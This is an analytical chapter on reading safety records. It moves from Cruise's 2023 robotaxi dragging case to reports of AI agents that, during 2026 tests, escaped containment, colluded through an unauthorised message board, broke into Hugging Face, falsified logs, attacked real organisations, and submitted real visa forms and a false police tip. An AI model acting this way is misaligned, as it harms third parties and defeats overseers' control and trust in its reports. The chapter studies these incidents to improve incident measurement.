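Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After their first million driverless miles, it compared their collisions with those of human ride-hailing drivers, and it refined the comparison in September 2023. According to Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than the human drivers and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the human rate for the riskier collisions as 11.76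 per million miles, so Cruise's rate was about three per million miles. If the benchmark was fair, that difference was too large to attribute to chance over a million miles. But many of these collisions injure nobody, so the figure was weak evidence about rarer and more severe crashes.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. After stopping, the car started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

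Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons. The first is a hidden-flaw argument: the dragging suggested that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" after hitting a pedestrian. The second is that Cruise did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. The department said the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the rest from another agency. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the decision and called for limits on the expansion of driverless cars.

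Cruise emphasized that a human driver had caused the original collision. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also said that a software update would have kept the car stationary. Cruise later published a review of its disclosures by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The review found that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials, with connection problems in three meetings, but had never mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. The review did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead.

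Koopman (2024), an independent engineer, disputed the idea that one software fault explained the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* uses the investigators' data to show that the car sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, failed to anticipate her collision with the other vehicle although it was tracking both, and braked too late to avoid her. The car then moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for remote staff to assess the situation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

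The DMV had good grounds for suspecting a flaw, and the recall confirmed one in the software of all 950 driverless units. Cruise's comparison with human drivers is not evidence against the flaw. Cruise estimated that a million miles would produce between 0.01 and 0.1 crashes of this kind, so a fleet with the flaw would have at least a 90% chance of driving that far without one. Lin and colleagues note that showing differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. But the DMV's order included no estimate of how often the flaw would cause harm and no comparison with human drivers, so it did not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall.

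The failure to disclose was a separate reason for caution. Regulators relied on Cruise to report its mileage and most details of its crashes, so an omission about the worst crash gave them reason to doubt its other reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, later disclosed that Cruise had added detail to four reports on other crashes.

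Showing that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October is good evidence about that crash, but Koopman's findings suggest the car could have failed in other ways. Checking on the road whether the update had lowered the rate of such a rare event would have taken at least tens of millions of miles, so regulators would have had to rely mainly on analyzing the causes.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, and its chief executive left soon afterwards. In 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report its mileage, the number of cars in operation and its software updates, which are needed to calculate a failure rate for each version. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation, and it received a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution for three years (U.S. Attorney's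 Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers a wider part of the record, with 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision and three in an injury. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 without judging whether the cars had been careful enough around pedestrians overall, because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business.

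### Telling a reason from a bias

A reviewer who gives extra weight to one part of a record should be able to name a reason that another person could check, such as the event's share of the total harm, a fault that engineers have traced or a change of version. It is not enough that a failure was shocking or recent. The reviewer should then ask whether the same reason would apply equally to an unusually good event or to a latest version that performed badly. The DMV passes the first part of this test because it named both of its reasons and others could examine them.

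Suppose that version 2 in the invented example had two failures in its first 500,000 sessions instead of none. Its rate would be 4 per million, twice the old one, and many reviewers would want to know what had gone wrong. Yet even at the old rate, a sample of that size would have two or more failures 26% of the time. A reviewer who would dismiss two failures because the sample is small should dismiss zero failures for the same reason.

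Exceptional successes are harder to weigh than severe failures, because judging both by the same method doesn't always give them equal weight. For example, a driverless car might avoid a crash that almost any human driver would have had. If the reviewer is adding up harms and benefits, the estimated harm avoided should be included in the total. If the reviewer is looking for a hidden flaw, the success may count for almost nothing, since a car that mishandles the moments after a collision could still be excellent at avoiding one. The reviewer is being consistent in giving this success little weight, because the calculation is the same one that made a severe failure so informative.

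System C from the earlier invented example had ten failures a month for eleven months and none in December. If failures occurred independently at the old rate, only about one month in 22,000 would have none. Something almost certainly changed, though it may have been how failures were reported rather than the system. If the developer can point to an update that explains the improvement, December deserves most of the weight in a forecast for the following year.

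## What does a report on a single incident show about the overall record?

A report on a single incident can explain in detail what went wrong, but it usually shows little about how often such incidents happen. Investigators of the Cruise crash could time the car's movements to a fraction of a second, yet the DMV suspended the fleet without an estimate of how often the same fault would hurt someone. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all published reports on AI agents that acted against real organisations during tests. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. These events happened outside ordinary customer use, but the reports show what can be concluded about a wider record from a single incident.

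### What an investigation contains

An incident investigation normally sets out a timeline, a cause, the people or organisations affected and the planned fixes. OpenAI covered all of these in its August 2026 technical report on the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

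OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July, but its timeline starts in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and some of the agents reached the internet without permission. On 27 June staff followed up a security alert and found similar activity in a test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made changes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

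OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their test tasks. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It plans fixes to containment, monitoring, model training and incident response.

To place this event in an overall record, a reader would also need to know how often similar behaviour occurred, how much the system was used, and what happened in comparable runs that ended without an incident. Investigations usually leave this information out because they start from a known harm and work backwards. OpenAI identified the May and June precursors to the July intrusion by tracing the history of that one intrusion, a method that is useful for finding causes but poorly suited to counting how often agents misbehave.

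### Two investigations of the same intrusion

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an account by outside investigators, published on the same day as OpenAI's. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

They had a much narrower task than OpenAI. They agreed with the company to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. A reader who wants to know about the overall record would probably first ask whether the intrusion was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement excluded that question. It also excluded whether the agents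 would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers after the incident. OpenAI could search its own systems, and it used outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but it was investigating its own conduct.

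Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis, expected there were more, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked. They also disclosed that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stood by their findings.

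The two overall conclusions differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and stresses that the test lacked the safeguards of its released products, which it says would have detected the activity. Wijk and colleagues emphasize that hundreds of agents worked together to cheat the test and joined the attack even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

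These accounts are compatible, but only OpenAI says firmly whether its products' safeguards would have worked. Wijk and colleagues thought one of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. Having two reports on the incident therefore does not mean that each confirms everything in the other.

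Getting more transcripts led the outside investigators to revise their report substantially. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, which OpenAI had selected because agents in them used the message board. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also describes the investigations of this and similar incidents as limited and voluntary, with important questions left open.

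### "About 700 of some 1,200 agents"

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The 1,200 were only the agents that had used the unauthorized message board, so the finding doesn't show that more than half of OpenAI's agents attack other companies when they get the chance. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same set of tests, and it withheld the exact number as commercially sensitive. The table uses two possible totals to show how much the share of agents involved depends on that number.

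| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the board at any time in the period | 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents launched, if there were 50,000 | 1.4% |

The top row shows how readily agents joined once they were in contact with others, which is useful for designing controls on communication between agents. The bottom two rows are closer to the risk from launching one more agent in the same test, but they are still not a rate for a deployed product. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5%, about 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers do use, but in the test it was told to exploit software and ran without its usual safeguards against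 cyberattacks.

The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 are not independent pieces of evidence. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, another posted a working copy of the method, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. If the first agent had failed, the number might have been close to zero. For estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one event than to 700, and repeating the test could produce a very different result.

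Comparable runs without an incident would also help test the investigators' explanation of the cause. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think these tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly. At least 6,000 agents would have had an impossible task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, at least 4,800 others, or 80% of the group, would never have used it. They may have given up, reported failure honestly or cheated alone. Knowing which they did would show whether impossible tasks usually lead to misconduct or do so only when agents can contact one another. The transcripts could not show this because OpenAI had selected them for signs of the intrusion or use of the board.

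### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI investigated a smaller event and published the total number of runs along with the number that went wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open access to the internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026 its monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and staff began an investigation within an hour. AISI reported a week later, in findings quoted by Cyber Daily, that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

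Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included at least one unsanctioned action. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would not give the percentage of runs affected, because several actions came from the same run. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of including an unsanctioned action, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The runs differed, however. AISI's blog post describes one challenge run 122 times, while the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) refers to two challenges. If the behaviour occurred mostly in one of them, 8.2% is too low for that challenge and too high for the other. The runs also involved seven models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 of the actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of another model, so nine of the ten affected runs were of Mythos 5.

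Mythos 5's higher count does not show that it was the more likely of the two models to misbehave, because the published totals do not give the number of runs for each model. Hypothetically, if AISI gave each model about 17 runs, the rates would be 53% for Mythos 5 and 6% for the other model. If Mythos 5 had 90 runs and the other model had four, the rates would be 10% and 25%, and the ranking would be reversed. Ranking the models by count therefore assumes that they had similar numbers of runs.

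AISI's test, like OpenAI's, cannot give a rate for customers' use, but it does provide a baseline for later tests. Suppose AISI ran an improved set of models through the same challenges 122 times and found no unsanctioned action. If the rate of unsanctioned action had not changed, the chance of that result would be 0.918<sup>122</sup>, or about one in 34,000, so luck would be a poor explanation. No similar calculation is possible for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI withheld the number of agents and the agents did not act independently.

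### Searching back through past logs

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

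Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed these incidents, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed them either. Without the search, the incidents would probably still be missing from the record. A developer can run such a search only if it keeps its logs, which Anthropic generally does for benchmark tests.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

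Dividing incidents by the number of logs searched would give a misleading trend. The July figures come to one affected run in about 23,500, and the September figures to one in about 69 million. The rate appears to fall nearly 3,000-fold, even though Anthropic had found another incident, because it had searched more logs. Most of the added logs probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack a real organisation. A better measure of exposure would be the number of cybersecurity runs in which the connection was open.

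Anthropic also changed its overall verdict. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had treated the internet as part of a simulation in its written reasoning. By September it thought it had relied too much on that reasoning. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

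In the July account, the newest of the three models stopped its attack once its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, while warning against firm comparisons. Staff later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of these repeats it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. A reviewer who had given the model credit for stopping would have been judging it by one favourable run.

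Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models under the same conditions. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways roughly 30% of the time. This comparison is better evidence of improvement than the original incidents, but Anthropic is unsure how well the results predict behaviour outside a simulation. The scenarios also recreate rare and dangerous situations, so the percentages don't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour, which Anthropic considers unlikely in ordinary use.

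METR will also investigate Anthropic's incidents, under different terms from its work at OpenAI. The initial agreement is for eight weeks, can be extended, and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These should at least let METR look for similar behaviour at other times.

### When it happened, when someone noticed and when the public heard

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups them into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using workarounds to reach restricted data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It presented them as examples and withheld the names of the organisations involved, so outsiders can't use them as a complete count.

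Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased research model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form. It did this several times in the same evaluation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the State Department processed. An evaluator could record these submissions as one recurring fault or as 20 incidents.

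In another case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports the department's account. The model was taking part in an automated test on randomly selected websites when it sent the tip on 18 July. The department's system marked the tip as spam before it reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

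These cases show why a safety record needs separate dates for when an incident occurred, when someone detected it and when the public heard about it.

| Event | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| AISI's 10 runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
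| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | by October | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

All dates are in 2026. The disclosure date for the Hugging Face intrusion also depends on which company's announcement is counted, because Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

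The false tip took 72 days to detect and another 11 to become public, while the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Better monitoring can shorten the time to detection, but people who already know what happened decide when to disclose it. A report that gives only the publication date doesn't separate these two delays, and it can make old behaviour look new. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, became public in September but involved an early version of a model that Anthropic had since replaced.

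Late detection also means that a period with no known incidents may later turn out to have had some. If Anthropic had reviewed its record on 30 June 2026, it would not have known about the January incident or any from April. By October, the known record for those six months included both, as well as the May visa applications. Mint cites an AI expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. That is only a suspicion, but Anthropic's first search missed a serious incident even though staff were looking for that kind of event.

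The most recent part of a record is the most vulnerable to this problem, because people have had the least time to search it. System C, in the earlier invented example, had ten failures a month until December, when it had none. The chance of this happening by luck was about one in 22,000, but that calculation assumed that the developer recorded every failure as soon as it happened. If failures continued at the old rate and the developer would, on average, have found only a proportion *d* of December's by the time it wrote its annual report, the expected number recorded would be 10*d*, and the chance of recording none would be *e*<sup>−10*d*</sup>.

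| Share of December's failures found in time | Failures expected in the report | Chance that the report shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 5 | about 1 in 150 |
| 10% | 1 | 37% |

If the developer usually finds half of its failures within a few weeks, C's clean December is still good evidence that something improved. If it usually finds only a tenth in that time, the clean month means very little. A reviewer can estimate the proportion from past incidents by comparing when each one occurred with when it was detected. The estimate will be too high if many old incidents remain undiscovered, because the comparison leaves them out.

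Searching for incidents can make a safety record seem to be getting worse when it isn't. Most of Anthropic's disclosures came after it started looking in July, so a chart by date of disclosure would make the record appear to worsen suddenly in the second half of 2026. A chart by date of occurrence would move some of those incidents back to the first half, but it would still show more incidents wherever Anthropic had searched hardest.

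## What do counts of reported incidents show?

A report on one incident shows little about how often such incidents happen, so it makes sense to collect many reports and count them. Most published counts come from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both rely mainly on news stories, so their totals depend on what journalists and editors choose to cover as well as on how AI systems behave.

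### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically. Human editors then decide whether an article describes a new incident, adds to an existing entry or falls outside the database's scope. Entry 1627, for example, combines 16 reports about a break-in during one of Anthropic's security tests. It is dated 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed the break-in, rather than when the break-in happened.

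Editors also keep adding old events to the AI Incident Database. In September 2026 they added entries on the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant and on an October 2024 knife attack in Zurich, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The lieutenant had used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife, and nothing in the entry suggests that the cameras malfunctioned. An entry therefore shows that an AI system played some part in a harm or near harm, but not necessarily that the system failed.

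The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the software works through the news in four-day windows, so a story that journalists return to weeks later can become a second entry. For example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry dated 2 December 2026 on Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic had agreed to in 2025.

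Many of the hazards are only warnings. Of the 17 entries at the top of the monitor's list on 2 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded only someone's concern about the future. One was Elon Musk's remark that AI could lead to human extinction, and another was the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Counting the hazards as incidents would have overstated the number of incidents by 58%.

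Both collections also contain entries that each cover many cases. An article about a pattern, such as chatbots giving teenagers harmful advice, can become a single entry even if it covers thousands of conversations. These entries make the count too low, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the overcounting from duplicates.

### Sorting incidents by type and severity

Someone has to classify the entries to show which kinds of incident are increasing or how severe they are. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project, does this for the AI Incident Database through its AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate every entry for severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The project's *Incident overview* classes about half of all incidents as intentional, a category that includes fraud and other deliberate misuse.

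MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of these classifications. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each. On severity, their agreement before discussion was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project also had eight language models classify the incidents, and several agreed with the final labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Because the reviewers often disagreed, this result does not show that the severity ratings are reliable.

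The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less often than chance would predict. The project then used a language model to find the causes of the errors and rewrote the instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classifications. However, the project tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. With so few incidents, a single changed label moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The project plans a larger study with separate test incidents.

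The choice of classifier could affect published figures. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% of incidents in the AI Act's prohibited tier and 35% in the high-risk tier, while the current page gives 5% and 26%. Some of the change may be real, since the two versions may cover different sets of incidents, but the percentages alone don't show how much comes from relabelling. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that still misclassifies some incidents but stores a short justification for every label, so others can check the labels.

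The same uncertainty would affect any severity-weighted total based on these ratings. Changing the weights changed the ranking of the invented systems A, B and C, so reviewers who agree only fairly well about severity could easily rank the same systems differently.

### The yearly totals

The most widely quoted incident counts appear in the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The previous edition gave 149 for 2023, so the total rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

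These numbers are provisional. Stanford HAI notes that the database's editors keep revising the counts for past years, and the research outlet Cybernews counted only 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that incidents with driverless cars were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Late reporting therefore makes the latest year's count much less complete for some kinds of incident than for others.

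No final figure for 2026 exists yet. The AI Incident Database grew from 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 by mid-2026, but this growth shows how fast editors added entries, some of them about earlier years. The OECD's monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. Its combined list of incidents and hazards then grew by roughly 745 a month, from about 17,629 in mid-September, according to an earlier copy of the OECD page, to about 19,565 in early December. This rate is not comparable with the January figure, which leaves out hazards.

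Other measures are more mixed. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. TIME, using the MIT tracker, reports that incidents involving misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with AI systems, such as delusions linked to chatbots, rose. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, but that share can fall without AI becoming safer, for example if journalists write more about company profits.

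Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, quote the AI Index series under a heading about the "acceleration of documented harm". They think the figures severely underestimate the true number of incidents, which is very likely correct, and treat the rise as a sign that safety checks are falling behind deployment. The series alone is not enough to show this, because the percentage growth was almost the same in both years and a rise of this size could have several other causes.

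### Three quantities in one number

Mengesha and colleagues identify three quantities that together determine a count. They are the amount of use, the failure rate and the proportion of failures that people notice and report. If *E* is exposure, *r* is the failure rate and *p* is the proportion of failures that reach the database, the expected count is

*N = E × r × p*.

From 2024 to 2025, *N* rose by 55%. A 55% increase in use would explain the whole rise, with no change in the failure rate or reporting. So would a 55% increase in the failure rate, with no change in use or reporting. Use could also have grown 2.5-fold while the failure rate halved and the proportion reported rose by 24%, since 2.5 × 0.5 × 1.24 = 1.55. In that case, AI would have become much safer per use even though more incidents were recorded.

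The share of harms that reach a database, *p*, is unknown and probably very small for some harms. A harm is included only if someone detects it, recognizes that AI was involved, records it and discloses it, and the database then picks it up and accepts it as within scope. If 80% of cases passed each of these six steps, 26% would reach the database. If half passed each step, fewer than 2% would. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user who posts it online is likely to be included. A credit-scoring system that penalizes certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English may never be, even if it harms many more people.

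Comparisons between products have the same problem. Voice&Data (2026) reports Cybernews's tally of the tools named in the 2025 incidents. ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The tally isn't adjusted for the number of users, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is about three times as dangerous as each of the others.

Adjusting roughly for traffic reverses the ranking. ChatGPT had 35 incidents, and the other three products had 33 between them. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main generative AI services at between about 60% and 75% over 2024 and 2025. If the share was 60%, the other three products had at most 40% of the traffic, and so at least 1.4 times as many incidents per unit of traffic as ChatGPT. If it was 75%, they had at least 2.8 times as many.

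These ratios do not show that ChatGPT is safer either. Web traffic leaves out much of the use of Gemini in Google Search and of Grok in the social network X. The incidents range from copyright disputes to deaths, and one incident can involve several products. Most of the 346 entries are not linked to any product, and journalists may mention ChatGPT more readily because readers know it. The tally supports the claim that all four products have been involved in reported incidents, but not a ranking of their safety.

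### Asking a question that a count can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating a change in harm from a change in use. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" Their main example is the self-harm study described earlier, which compares the number of conversations with harmful replies in 2024 and 2025.

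Fixing all four parts in advance prevents an analyst from changing the definition halfway through. It also helps show when a question is too narrow. If an analyst asks about completed suicides among teenagers, a database may contain few exact matches and many near matches, such as suicides among adults or attempts by teenagers. Under this method, a high ratio of near matches to exact ones is a sign that the question needs widening.

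The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings. Tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company figures. Tier 3 is a range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. Confidence in the final result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker estimate.

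The direction of harm per use and the direction of exposure together determine the classification.

| Classification | Harm per use | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue existing measures |
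| Unclassifiable | At least one direction is unclear | At least one direction is unclear | Better data |

Incident counts can be more reliable for comparing two periods than for estimating the harm in either one. If a database captures 2% of harms in both years, each total is far too low, but the ratio between them is correct. The ratio will be wrong if the captured proportion changes, for example because a lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases.

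### Chatbots and self-harm

In this method, incident databases give only a minimum for the amount of harm, and the self-harm case shows that even this minimum can be uninformative.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
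| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and bundles | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Estimates of the increase from the same two databases range from threefold to more than five-thousandfold. Two bundled entries account for nearly all of the largest increase. One covers an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. The other uses OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure measures people at risk rather than bad replies, so it should not count as harm. The method's own software also does not report a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

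Mengesha and colleagues therefore used company figures for their main estimate. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US. They divided the number of US users by OpenAI's share of traffic to estimate how many people in the US used any chatbot, which rose from about 34 million to 243 million a week. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to all chatbots and added up the months, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

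The estimate of how many of these conversations went badly uses OpenAI's grades for its own models. It puts the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore rose by a factor of 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3. Harm per relevant conversation fell from 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 to 4 / 12 = 0.33, which is 0.56 times the earlier rate. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is close to correct.) The classification is "mitigating". Relevant conversations became safer on average, but the number of bad ones rose by 1.6 million. Someone choosing a chatbot would care most about the rate, and a public health official about the total.

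### How much the result depends on OpenAI

The estimates use the same 60% for all of 2024 and the first seven months of 2025, so the whole fall in harm per conversation comes from the lower percentages after July 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and later updated it. The case study works out what would follow if OpenAI's finding that its newer models respond better were true of every chatbot, so it is not independent evidence that chatbots improved.

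That finding also has limits. OpenAI graded replies in "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. It had published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, and replies tend to get worse in long conversations. If these problems affected all the models equally, the direction could still be right even though the absolute numbers would be wrong, but if the grading favoured newer models, the direction could be wrong too.

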